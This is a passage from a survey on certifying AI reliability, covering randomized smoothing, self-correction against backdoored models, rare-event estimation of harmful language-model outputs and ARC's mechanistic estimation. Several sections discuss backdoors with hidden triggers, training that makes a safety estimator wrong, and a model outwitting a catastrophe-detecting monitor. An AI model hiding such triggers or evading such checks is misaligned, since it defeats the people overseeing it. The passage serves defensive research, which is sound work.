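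*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes smoothing as still the leading method for large networks, because it works with any network design and scales well. It also notes that each certificate typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of runs, and that smoothing was designed for classification. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly because ordinary networks don't work well on noisy inputs. Cohen and colleagues addressed this by training the network on noisy images. A later approach uses an image-generating model to remove most of the noise from each copy before the network classifies it.

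*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to a language model that detects attacks in network traffic. In every comparison, the smoothed model resisted test attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to conservative certificates, which are based on only 200 noisy copies. That probably explains part of the gap, but the attacks were also designed against a different model, and attacks designed against the smoothed model might have succeeded more often. The two percentages also have different denominators, because the attack figure excludes inputs that the model got wrong before any attack.

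### What a certificate against small changes leaves out

Smoothing guarantees that the answer stays the same, but that answer may still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and gives one class 75% of the time. Smoothing would certify that class for every image. It can also certify the wrong answer for an image that an attacker has already altered. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. They conclude that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They are criticizing how people interpret the certificates, and the theorem still holds.

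The guarantee also covers only a narrow set of alterations. Rotating a photograph slightly changes thousands of pixels, so the rotated version can easily lie outside the radius even though a person sees the same scene. Researchers have extended smoothing to rotations and other geometric changes, to noise that isn't normally distributed, and to data that isn't continuous. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends it to attacks that change some of the labels in the training data. But each extension certifies only the kind of change it was built for. A developer could smooth the office assistant by randomly replacing words in each request, and might prove that changing any two words leaves the decision the same. That would be a defect for a request like "don't delete the old drafts", because changing two words can reverse its meaning, and the decision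 should then change too.

A model can also be wrong throughout the neighbourhood of an input. Someone who supplies a model with a hidden backdoor can corrupt its answers for an image and everything near it, so that the model gives the same wrong answer for all the noisy copies. A defence against this has to query the model on inputs further away.

### Testing for a pattern across all inputs

Some functions have a pattern that connects inputs, however far apart. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, showed how to use such patterns to test a program and then correct its answers. Their work helped found property testing, which studies how to decide from a few queries whether a function has some property or is far from every function that has it.

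The standard example is linearity, which means that $f(x)+f(y)=f(x+y)$ for every $x$ and $y$. In the simplest version, inputs are strings of bits, the output is a single bit, and addition ignores carrying, so that $1+1=0$. To test whether a program computes a linear function:

1. Draw two inputs $x$ and $y$ uniformly at random.
2. Run the program on $x$, on $y$ and on $x+y$.
3. Reject the program if the first two outputs don't add up to the third.

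A linear function always passes. In lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Dana Moshkovitz proves that if a function differs from every linear function on at least a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, each round rejects it with probability at least $2\delta/9$, and mentions that a more advanced argument improves this bound to $\delta$. With the improved bound, if a program passes 299 rounds, the tester can be 95% confident that the program agrees with some linear function on more than 99% of inputs.

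An ordinary test with 299 inputs would give the same bound, but the tester would need an oracle that supplies the right answers. The linearity test compares the program's outputs only with each other, so it can't detect a program that computes the wrong linear function, such as one that always returns 0. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes an extra check that catches this error for some functions. If a program calculates remainders, increasing the input by 1 must increase the remainder by 1, except when it wraps round to zero, so a program that always returns 0 fails the check.

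### Repairing a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs

Suppose a program computes the intended linear function correctly on 99% of inputs, and the remaining 1% could be anywhere. A user wants the answer for one particular input, $x_0$, which may be one of the bad ones. Instead of running the program on $x_0$, the user draws a random $x$ and calculates

$$f(x_0+x)+f(x)$$

In this arithmetic $x+x=0$, so for the intended function the result equals the value at $x_0$. Both $x_0+x$ and $x$, taken separately, are uniformly random inputs, so the program gets each wrong at most 1% of the time. The sum is therefore right at least 98% of the time, whatever $x_0$ is. The user repeats this with fresh random inputs and takes the majority answer.

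| Votes | Runs of the program | Chance of a wrong answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 9 | 18 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 15 | 30 | 1 in 6.8 billion |

These chances apply to every input, including one chosen by an attacker, because they come from random draws that the attacker doesn't control. Thirty runs per answer achieve a failure rate of one in a billion, whereas showing that rate by counting failures takes about 3 billion clean tests. The premise that the program is wrong on at most 1% of inputs still needs support, and voting can't make up for it being false. Supporting it also takes few tests. About 2,060 clean rounds of the linearity test would reduce the chance of accepting a program that is further than 1% from linear to one in a billion, although the tester would still have to check that the linear function is the right one.

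The number of votes needed rises slowly as the tolerated chance of error, $\delta$, gets smaller. For functions close to one that copies or reverses a single input bit, a lemma in *Classes Testable with $O(1/\epsilon)$ Queries for $\epsilon$ Below an $n$-Independent Threshold* (2026) gives a number proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of inputs on which the program is wrong.

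A similar method repairs multiplication programs. Warmbrand splits each of the two numbers into two random parts, so the product becomes the sum of four products of random numbers, with a small correction for numbers that wrap round. A program that is wrong 1 time in 16 gets all four right at least three-quarters of the time, which is often enough for a majority vote to work. The same method works for multiplying matrices and polynomials.

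These functions are all randomly self-reducible, which means that one can compute the value at any input from the values at other inputs, each random on its own. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning Randomized Reductions* that for over 40 years experts had to find such relations by hand. Their program, which automates the search, found relations for 43 of 80 mathematical functions by fitting equations to sampled values, and for 64 when a language model suggested which inputs to compare. One was the first known relation for the sigmoid, which many neural networks use in their units. This doesn't make the networks themselves repairable, because a network combines thousands of such units and the combination need not have such a relation.

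### Repairing learned models

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies self-correction to models that may contain backdoors. In its example, a tax authority buys a fraud detector from an outside company. The detector is 90% accurate, but the company has secretly made it approve certain people's returns. Earlier work had shown that some backdoors cannot be detected without breaking standard encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues aim to remove backdoors without finding them first, which they compare to washing germs off one's hands.

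The method would also work against Filan's hypothetical system that misbehaves when given the factors of RSA-2048. If the task were to compute a linear function, the user would send the system random inputs instead of those factors, so the trigger would almost certainly never appear.

The method of Goldwasser and colleagues works only if the correct answers follow a known pattern, at least approximately, such as a linear function or a polynomial. It requires nothing of the model except good average accuracy, which anyone can check with a modest random sample. But the pattern in the correct answers has to be assumed, and the tax authority would need some reason to believe that fraud follows one.

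For bit strings, $x_0+x$ is always a valid, uniformly random input, but for real-valued measurements in a limited range, subtracting a random input from $x_0$ can give a point outside the range or in a part of it where the model is unreliable. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a straight line through $x_0$ so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed. They run the model at both points, extend the line through the two outputs to $x_0$, repeat this several times and take the median. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of measurements.

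The more measurements an input contains, the more accurate the model must be. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$ at an input $x_0$ with $n$ measurements, the model's typical error must be below $\delta/(20n)$. For a function of the 150,528 numbers in an image, the typical error would have to be about 3 million times smaller than the error the user will accept. An improved version makes this requirement grow somewhat more slowly when the noise in the true answers is harmless, but for polynomials the requirement grows much faster. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

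### Monotonic and concave predictions

Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024) use property testing in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* on models whose answers follow a less exact pattern. One such pattern is monotonicity, where a prediction moves in only one direction as some input increases. For example, predicted survival should never improve as a cancer patient's stage gets worse. Another is concavity, where each extra unit of an input adds no more to the prediction than the last.

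They leave the trained model alone and surround its predictions with a band. If the model predicts $f(X)$, the band runs from $f(X)-\lambda^-$ to $f(X)+\lambda^+$. A wide enough band has room for a monotonic function even if the model's own predictions go up and down. The procedure finds how wide it has to be:

1. Take a record from a calibration set, and make a second version of it with a different value for the relevant input.
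2. For a prediction that should fall as the input rises, reject the pair if the band at the higher value lies entirely above the band at the lower value. No decreasing function could fit both.
3. Repeat for all the calibration records and find the share that lead to a rejection.
4. Use the narrowest band for which this share, with a small adjustment for the size of the calibration set, is at most a chosen level $\alpha$.

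The last step is conformal risk control, which keeps the expected rate of some error on a new example below $\alpha$. With 1,435 calibration records and $\alpha$ at 1%, it allows at most 13 rejections.

Overman and colleagues then prove a bound on the chance that the band is badly wrong. Call the band $\varepsilon$-far if every monotonic function leaves it on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and let $\rho(\varepsilon)$ be the least probability with which one round rejects such a band. Then

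$$\Pr(\text{the band is }\varepsilon\text{-far})\le\frac{\alpha}{\rho(\varepsilon)}$$

Bands that are $\varepsilon$-far cause rejections at a rate of at least $\rho(\varepsilon)$, and the average rejection rate is at most $\alpha$, so the probability of ending up with such a band is at most $\alpha/\rho(\varepsilon)$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1% and a round catches an $\varepsilon$-far band 20% of the time, that probability is at most 5%. If one round catches too few of these bands, the tester can combine several rounds, but this uses up the calibration data faster.

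A trial of the method used 9,568 records from a power station, whose output should fall as the exhaust vacuum reading rises. The tester rejected the original model's predictions 75% of the time.

| | Rejections | Total width of band | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75% | 0 | 10.19 |
| Band with $\alpha$ = 10% | 10% | 1.27 | 10.47 |
| Band with $\alpha$ = 5% | 5% | 2.70 | 11.42 |
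| Band with $\alpha$ = 1% | 1% | 5.72 | 14.46 |
| Model trained to be monotonic | 0% | 0 | 16.21 |

Overman and colleagues calculated the bands' errors using single predictions picked from inside them. These predictions were more accurate than those of the model trained to be monotonic, a result the researchers call fortuitous. The strictest band is nearly twice as wide as the original model's typical error of about 3.2.

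The guarantee is only that a nearly monotonic function probably fits inside the band, and it covers only the inputs in a finite calibration set. The model itself is unchanged, and a very wide band would meet the guarantee without being useful. For anyone who needs a strictly monotonic model and is able to retrain, retraining is the better option because the constraint then holds by design. The band is for people who have bought or downloaded a model that they can't change.

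Better models won't necessarily remove the need for this. Using a simplified mathematical model of a neural network, Overman and colleagues show that if the training labels contain a small bias that breaks the property, a network with enough parameters to learn the bias will break the property too, no matter how much data it is trained on.

Overman and colleagues consider their method closest to that of Yadkori and others, who used conformal risk control to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. They left action-taking systems to future research. The later work on backdoors and on automatic discovery of relations extends the research on self-correction, and it also deals mainly with mathematical functions.

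### Which properties of language models have this kind of structure?

In arithmetic, tests on random inputs can support conclusions about untested ones. If a language model multiplies large random numbers correctly 95% of the time, a user could split any multiplication problem into random parts, have the model solve them, repeat this with different splits, and take the most common answer, although a calculator would need less computation.

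Some behaviour should also change in only one direction, like the predictions of the power station model. Removing the user's approval from a conversation should never make the office assistant more likely to delete a file. A developer can take 3,000 real conversations, run each with and without the approval, and count the pairs in which the assistant deletes a file only when the approval is missing. No one has to judge what counts as adequate approval, so the test avoids the hardest part of the oracle problem. If the developer finds no such pairs, the usual bound of 0.1% applies to the share of conversations where this happens. An assistant that deletes files regardless of approval would also pass, so this test can only supplement a direct one.

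Symmetry allows something closer to self-correction. In many tasks the right decision doesn't depend on what the files are called. Suppose the assistant decides wrongly for 1% of names, perhaps because of a backdoor. The developer can ask the assistant five times what it would do, replacing the names with new random ones each time, and carry out only the majority decision. The chance of a wrong decision falls to about 1 in 100,000 for any original name. The vote has to come before the action, since voting afterward can't restore a deleted file.

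But renaming produces only other versions of the same situation, whereas in the linear case the random inputs range over the whole domain, so good average performance helps on every input. If the assistant misunderstands a request, it will misunderstand it under every set of file names, and all the votes will agree on a wrong answer. Renaming can also remove useful information, such as a folder name like "keep until audit".

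Nobody has found a relation that ties the right behaviour in one situation to the right behaviour in random others, either for honesty or for the fully general rule "never delete a file without confirmation". For example, there is no known way for an assistant to answer an email properly by splitting it into two random emails and adding up the replies.

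## Can rare failures be estimated without waiting to see one?

Even when no known pattern connects one input to another, a developer can try to learn more from each run than whether the model passed. One approach is to make failures more common during testing, then correct the estimated failure rate for that change. Another is to work out the failure rate from the model's weights.

### Importance sampling

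Suppose the office assistant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying a file on one particular task. To estimate that chance by importance sampling, the developer builds a reckless version of the assistant, runs it instead, and counts each failure as a fraction of a failure, according to how much less likely the original was to produce it. If $p(x)$ is the original's probability of producing response $x$, $q(x)$ is the reckless version's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ runs is

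$$\hat r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate $p$ and $q$ by multiplying them.

If the reckless version fails 10% of the time, 1,000 runs produce about 100 failures. If each failing response is 10,000 times more likely from the reckless version than from the original assistant, each counts as 0.0001 of a failure. The original's estimated failure rate is then 0.01/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 9.5% of that figure. Testing the original directly would take about 11 million runs to match this precision.

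The method can go badly wrong without warning. Suppose the original also has a 4 in 100,000 chance of deleting a cloud file, but the reckless version does so only once in a million runs. The true failure rate is then 5 in 100,000. In 99.9% of cases, 1,000 reckless runs include no cloud deletion, and the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000 with the same small standard error. In the other 0.1%, a cloud deletion counts as 40 failures and pushes the estimate to about 4%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, but almost every individual estimate is about a fifth of the true rate.

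Taking half the runs from the original assistant limits this problem, because no failure can then count as more than two. But the developer still has to rely on ordinary counting for any kind of failure that the reckless version doesn't show, and 500 clean runs of the original only bound the rate of cloud deletions at about 0.6%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made importance sampling work for full responses from language models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. To show why it's needed, they first put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

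The method built an unsafe version of each model by comparing the model's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the difference to its activity as it wrote. It kept this version close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by switching back to the original partway through a response. The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

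That agreement covers only failures common enough to check. The reference figures came from 10,000 samples per request, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. One published estimate, for the model Phi-4, is 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 samples with no harmful answer can't distinguish that from 1 in 10,000. The estimates also depend heavily on wording. Rewording that same request, without trying to trick the model, raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000, so a tiny probability for one wording is little evidence of how often users will get harmful answers.

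The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack. It also relies on a judge model to recognise harm, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

Multilevel splitting needs no reckless version. It needs a score $s$ that rises as the model gets closer to failing, with failure at some value $\tau$. For a series of thresholds $L_0<L_1<\dots<L_K$, where $L_0=-\infty$ and $L_K=\tau$,

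$$\Pr(s\ge\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

The developer estimates each factor separately:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs and score them.
2. Set a threshold that the top 100 reach, and discard the other 900.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, then make random changes to the copies, undoing any change that takes the score below the threshold. The changes must follow a rule that keeps the copies representative of all inputs above it.
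4. Repeat until the threshold reaches $\tau$, then multiply the fractions that survived.

If 10% of the copies survive each of six stages, the estimated probability is 1 in a million. The standard error is about 23% of that estimate if the random changes work perfectly. Direct sampling would need over 18 million runs to be as precise, while splitting needs 6,000 scored inputs plus the runs used to change the copies.

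*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that Webb and colleagues used splitting in 2019 to assess the robustness of image classifiers. Images suit the method because a tiny change to the pixels usually changes the score only a little. Splitting doesn't work when the score stays the same as inputs get closer to causing a failure. Filan's imagined system that misbehaves on seeing the factors of RSA-2048 would score the same on every wrong pair of numbers, so the scores couldn't guide the search toward the right pair.

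Text is harder than images because a word can't be changed slightly. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) therefore split responses while the model is still writing them. They start many responses with equal weights that sum to 1. At each checkpoint, they group the unfinished responses by how likely failure looks, then copy some and drop others so that every group has about the same number. Each group's total weight stays the same. If two unfinished responses with a combined weight of 0.002 become 20 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.0001. The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that fail, and it is unbiased however the responses are grouped.

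Precision still depends heavily on good grouping. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model that turned one opening into a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. They got this reference figure from about a million direct samples, which implies only 13 toxic stories. They then gave each method 14,336 samples per attempt and repeated the experiment with 40 random seeds. The direct sampling row below is calculated from the reference figure.

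| Method | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation between attempts | Attempts that gave zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 1.67 | 3.7 | 11% |
| Splitting, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91% |
| Splitting, grouped by toxicity so far | 1.86 | 4.8 | 6% |
| Splitting, grouped by internal activity, then toxicity | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% |

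Grouping by toxicity alone did worse than direct sampling, probably because the first few words of a story rarely show where it is going. The model's internal activity was more informative at that stage. But even the best version only matched direct sampling with about twice as many samples, and a typical estimate could be off by more than the quantity being estimated. The averages over 40 attempts are also too noisy to tell the methods apart, with standard errors from about 0.3 to 1.1.

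Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. On another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score that counts as a failure from 5 to 3 and reused the old samples. The splitting estimates that used internal activity stayed within about 2% of the reference, while estimates from two methods that had concentrated on the original kind of failure were roughly 60% too low. Developers often revise what counts as a violation, so reusing samples could save them a lot of repeated work.

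### Checking the methods against known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a benchmark for estimating how often a particular token is a model's top prediction, using tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. To measure the true probabilities fairly accurately, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds, such as strings resembling code or Spanish, through transformers with one, two or four layers.

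Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the target token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, works on the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token. It splits each recorded pattern of activity into the part that favours the target token and everything else, then pairs every first part with every second part. A thousand recorded patterns give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original thousand did. The method assumes the two parts vary independently.

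In one set of results, where a lower score is better, guessing the same constant for every token scored 6.5 on average, the recombination method 3.8 and the better of the two search methods 2.2. But Parulekar and Liu point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer with a real model wouldn't know. Without that adjustment, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no triggering input. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because the parts weren't independent.

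Parulekar and Liu's method applies splitting to the internal activity. Its estimates were centred closer to the truth but varied more from token to token. For the two methods that use internal activity, the spread of errors ranged from a factor of 4 to a factor of more than 1,000 (0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten). Some of the error is in the reference probabilities used to check the estimates, since a probability of one in a billion is based on about four observed cases. Their method can also count patterns of activity that no actual text would produce. They describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

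Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate the failure rate depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system may reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, and Parulekar and Liu found that recombination performed best when they penalised underestimates heavily. But a method that overestimated on eight artificial input types may not do so on the next model.

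### From a small test to a large deployment

In 2025, Jones and colleagues instead asked how bad the worst query will be once millions of people use the model. According to Angell and colleagues, the method estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each query in a modest set, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set.

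If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose risk is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent queries exceeds it is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

Suppose one query in 100,000 has more than a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer. In a deployment with a million queries, at least one such query is almost certain to appear, but a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none. The developer then has to estimate that rate from the milder queries in the test, using how quickly queries become rarer as their risk rises. This works if the worst queries are extreme versions of ordinary ones. If they have a separate cause, such as a rare file format that the assistant misreads, the milder queries can't be used to predict them. The method also requires the test queries to come from the deployment distribution.

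Jones and colleagues thought finding each query's risk by sampling would take too much compute, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful response as a stand-in, which can miss other harmful responses. Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with importance sampling estimates and reported accurate forecasts. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random and used about 2,300 to predict the worst of the other 5,400. This was a mild test because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first, and both probably included rewordings of the same 309 requests. A forecast from thousands of queries to billions would depend much more on the shape of the fitted curve.

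### Estimating from structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to calculate failure rates from the model itself. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an essay from 2025, gives an example of how much this could save. Suppose a program called a catastrophe detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. An analyst who studies the detector and the model discovers that the conditions are independent, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then

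$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}$$

Seeing one such failure by random sampling would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Estimating the probability of each of the three conditions separately takes about a million samples per condition, or 3 million in total. That is a bare minimum, because a million samples have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition, and missing any of the three makes the estimate zero. With 100 million samples per condition, the standard error falls to about 17%, and the total of 300 million is still far below $10^{18}$.

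This method can use fewer samples only if we know that the conditions are independent. Suppose that for one input in a billion, a common cause makes all three hold at once. Each condition's rate rises by only 0.1%, too little to detect even with 300 million samples, but the true catastrophe rate is a billion times the estimate. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting among three versions of a program applies here too. The analyst needs a reason, based on how the model works, to believe that the conditions are independent.

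ARC has no formal definition of a "mechanistic" estimate, but its working rule is that the estimate must be made without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1 for each of $2^n$ possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average near 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only $100/2^n$, because it combines the 100 known outputs with the original prediction for the rest. Raising it to 1 would require explaining what in the network makes it always output 1.

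The goal of the research is the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. It says that every network design has an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and every set of weights $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ no longer than roughly the weights themselves, such that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ the estimator:

- takes no longer than running the network about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times
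- is on average at least as accurate as the mean of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs
- is mechanistic.

ARC writes the accuracy condition as

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

Here $M_\theta(c,x)$ is the network's output, $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a randomly chosen context. The context is included because, with only one average to estimate, the explanation could simply contain the answer. It is too short to contain the answers for every context.

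The principle is limited to matching sampling, because some facts about a network may have no explanation shorter than checking them. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will far outperform it on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit. This hope rests partly on the no-coincidence principle, the idea that any behaviour too striking to be chance has a structural reason.

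### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed estimator computes a network's average output without running any inputs through it. It tracks cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from one.

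For example, a single unit might multiply two independent standard normal inputs by 3 and 4 and add the results, giving a sum with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The unit then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. After ReLU, a normal variable with mean 0 has an average equal to its original standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the unit's average output is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99.

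After the first layer, the values are no longer exactly normal. For a whole network, the method proceeds like this:

1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, $K$, and start with the known cumulants of the inputs.
2. When the network multiplies by a matrix of weights, update the cumulants with an exact formula.
3. When it applies ReLU or a similar function, approximate the new cumulants with a series, dropping the terms beyond the chosen order.
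4. Repeat for each layer, and report the first-order cumulant of the output.

Tracking more orders takes more work but usually gives a better answer in a wide network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) analyzes ARC's method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple networks of fully connected layers. It proves that for a fixed number of layers, random weights, polynomial activation functions and a small enough error $\varepsilon$, the method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of units per layer. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

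The tests used ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and up to 256 units per layer. At the largest width, the improved versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four, for the same amount of arithmetic. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The gains in running time are smaller because the current code spends most of its time on steps that add little to the arithmetic count.

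The results for rare events are more relevant to certification. The researchers estimated how often one output of a four-layer network would exceed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. For events that occur about once in 570,000 samples, the typical error was under 30%. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the events were almost as rare as 1 in 57 million. At these rates, sampling with the same amount of arithmetic does worse than always guessing zero.

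The 30% is an average over many random networks. Passing 5,695 tests without a failure gives a much weaker result, a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,900, but that bound holds for any network.

### Training against the estimate

ARC wants to use such estimates both during and after training. If a failure happens once in a billion inputs, 100 million random training examples have a 90% chance of not including it, in which case the model gets no signal to avoid it. An estimate computed from the weights can change with each small adjustment to them, so training can reduce the estimated failure rate without observing a failure.

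*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal account of the plan, describes the intended steps. Developers would monitor training for new structure in the weights, turn that structure into an explanation the estimator can use, estimate the chance of catastrophe on the relevant inputs, and adjust the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

So far, Wu and colleagues have tried training against an estimate on a tiny example, in which a network with 8 units per layer learned to imitate a random one with 16. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less reliable as the network stopped being random.

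That suspicion matters because the plan relies on training to lower the estimate, and training will do so in whatever way is easiest, including by making the estimator wrong. Suppose training cuts the rate of each condition in the catastrophe detector from one in a million to one in 10 million, but also makes the three conditions always occur together. If the estimator still multiplies the rates, its estimate falls from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-21}$, while the true rate rises from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-7}$. As with a flawed test oracle, a small average error over random networks doesn't prevent this, because training may select the networks on which the error is large. The plan therefore needs an estimator that stays accurate even for weights chosen to make it wrong.

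Someone could scramble a model's finished weights so thoroughly that nobody could analyse them, so ARC proposes recording structure as it forms during training. A program would track training and build the explanation alongside the model, ideally using no more compute than training itself.

A regulator who received only the finished model and its explanation would also have to trust whoever had monitored the training, because ARC's version of the principle doesn't require the estimator to check that its explanation is true. ARC argues that this is acceptable because the program that monitors training would come with its own guarantee of accuracy. Making explanations checkable could multiply the running time by the number of parameters, which is infeasible for a model with billions of them.

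### What ARC says is missing

The proven results cover random networks, not the trained models that need certifying. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights, where only the second layer is trained. According to the later account, ARC has no general way to describe structure to an estimator and hasn't fully understood even one non-trivial example. Continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag", according to the same account.

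Another gap is the distribution of real inputs. The experiments used normally distributed random numbers, whose starting cumulants are known exactly, but nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask an office assistant to move files. ARC would accept ordinary sampling here, on the grounds that training may have shaped the model to look safe, while nothing has shaped people's requests to fool the tester. This is reasonable for everyday use, but attackers do choose their requests to cause failure. Sampling the inputs also leaves the final estimate with the usual limits of sampling.

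Finally, the estimator needs a mathematically precise definition of the failure. The definition can be too slow to use in practice, but it has to assign a definite score to every output or outcome. A threshold on one number is easy to define, while "the assistant destroyed something the user wanted" is not. The account calls this the most neglected part of the plan. Using another AI system as the catastrophe detector would provide an imperfect definition, because a model cleverer than the detector might find catastrophic outputs that the detector classifies as harmless.

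### How much confidence an estimate deserves

Unlike a sampling bound, an estimate that relies on structure or on a reckless version of the model is only as good as the choice of structure or version. The developer therefore needs evidence that the estimator is reliable.

A developer can test an estimator on models whose failure rates are known. If the developer draws 299 models at random from some population, measures each one's failure rate by brute force, and finds that the estimate is never more than ten times too low, they can say with 95% confidence that the estimator makes an error that large on fewer than 1% of models in that population. If developers will train against the estimate, the 299 models must have gone through the same kind of training. Brute force can also only check rates that are high enough to measure. Below about one in a billion, even the 4.3 billion runs in Wu and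 Hilton's benchmark produce too few failures to measure the rate accurately.

The estimator's reliability limits how much confidence a very small estimate can justify. Suppose the estimate is one in a trillion, but there is a 1% chance that the estimator has missed a cause of failure and the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The expected failure rate is then about one in a million. Improving the estimate to one in a quadrillion would change almost nothing, whereas halving the chance of a missed cause would halve the risk. Running 3 million ordinary tests without a failure would help even more, because a model that failed once in 10,000 tasks would almost certainly fail at least one of them.

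High estimates are easier to act on than low ones. When applied to text, importance sampling and splitting produce failing responses that a person can read and confirm, so the developer can start fixing the problem even if the estimated rate is inaccurate. A low estimate can mean that the model is safe or that the method missed the failures. Until an estimator has a track record on trained models of the same kind, a certificate should give the bound from direct tests as its guarantee and state the lower estimate separately, with its assumptions.

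## Does high confidence require formal proof?

A formal proof that a model has some property covers every input its assumptions allow, including the one in a trillion that tests and estimates would probably miss. Some researchers conclude that people shouldn't run powerful AI systems without such a proof.

### The argument for proof

The argument has four premises:

1. Some failures of a powerful AI system would be irreversible, so nobody could correct the system after the first one.
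2. Such a failure may happen only in rare circumstances.
3. A capable system searches for ways to reach its goal and may find one that its developers never considered.
4. Tests reveal nothing about a kind of situation that they don't contain.

If all four premises are true, a test with no failures can't justify running the system, and the developer needs evidence that covers every case. The fourth premise has exceptions, such as a network whose output can't change quickly between test points, but that limit on the rate of change must itself be proved.

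The third premise makes the second more worrying, because a search can find a bad outcome that random inputs would almost never produce. In a 2015 essay for MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Nate Soares illustrated this with an experiment by Bird and Layzell. They used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillating circuit. One design didn't use the capacitors, which human engineers treat as essential. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit worked in the laboratory but would have failed in a room without a computer. Tests on a simulated board wouldn't have revealed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves.

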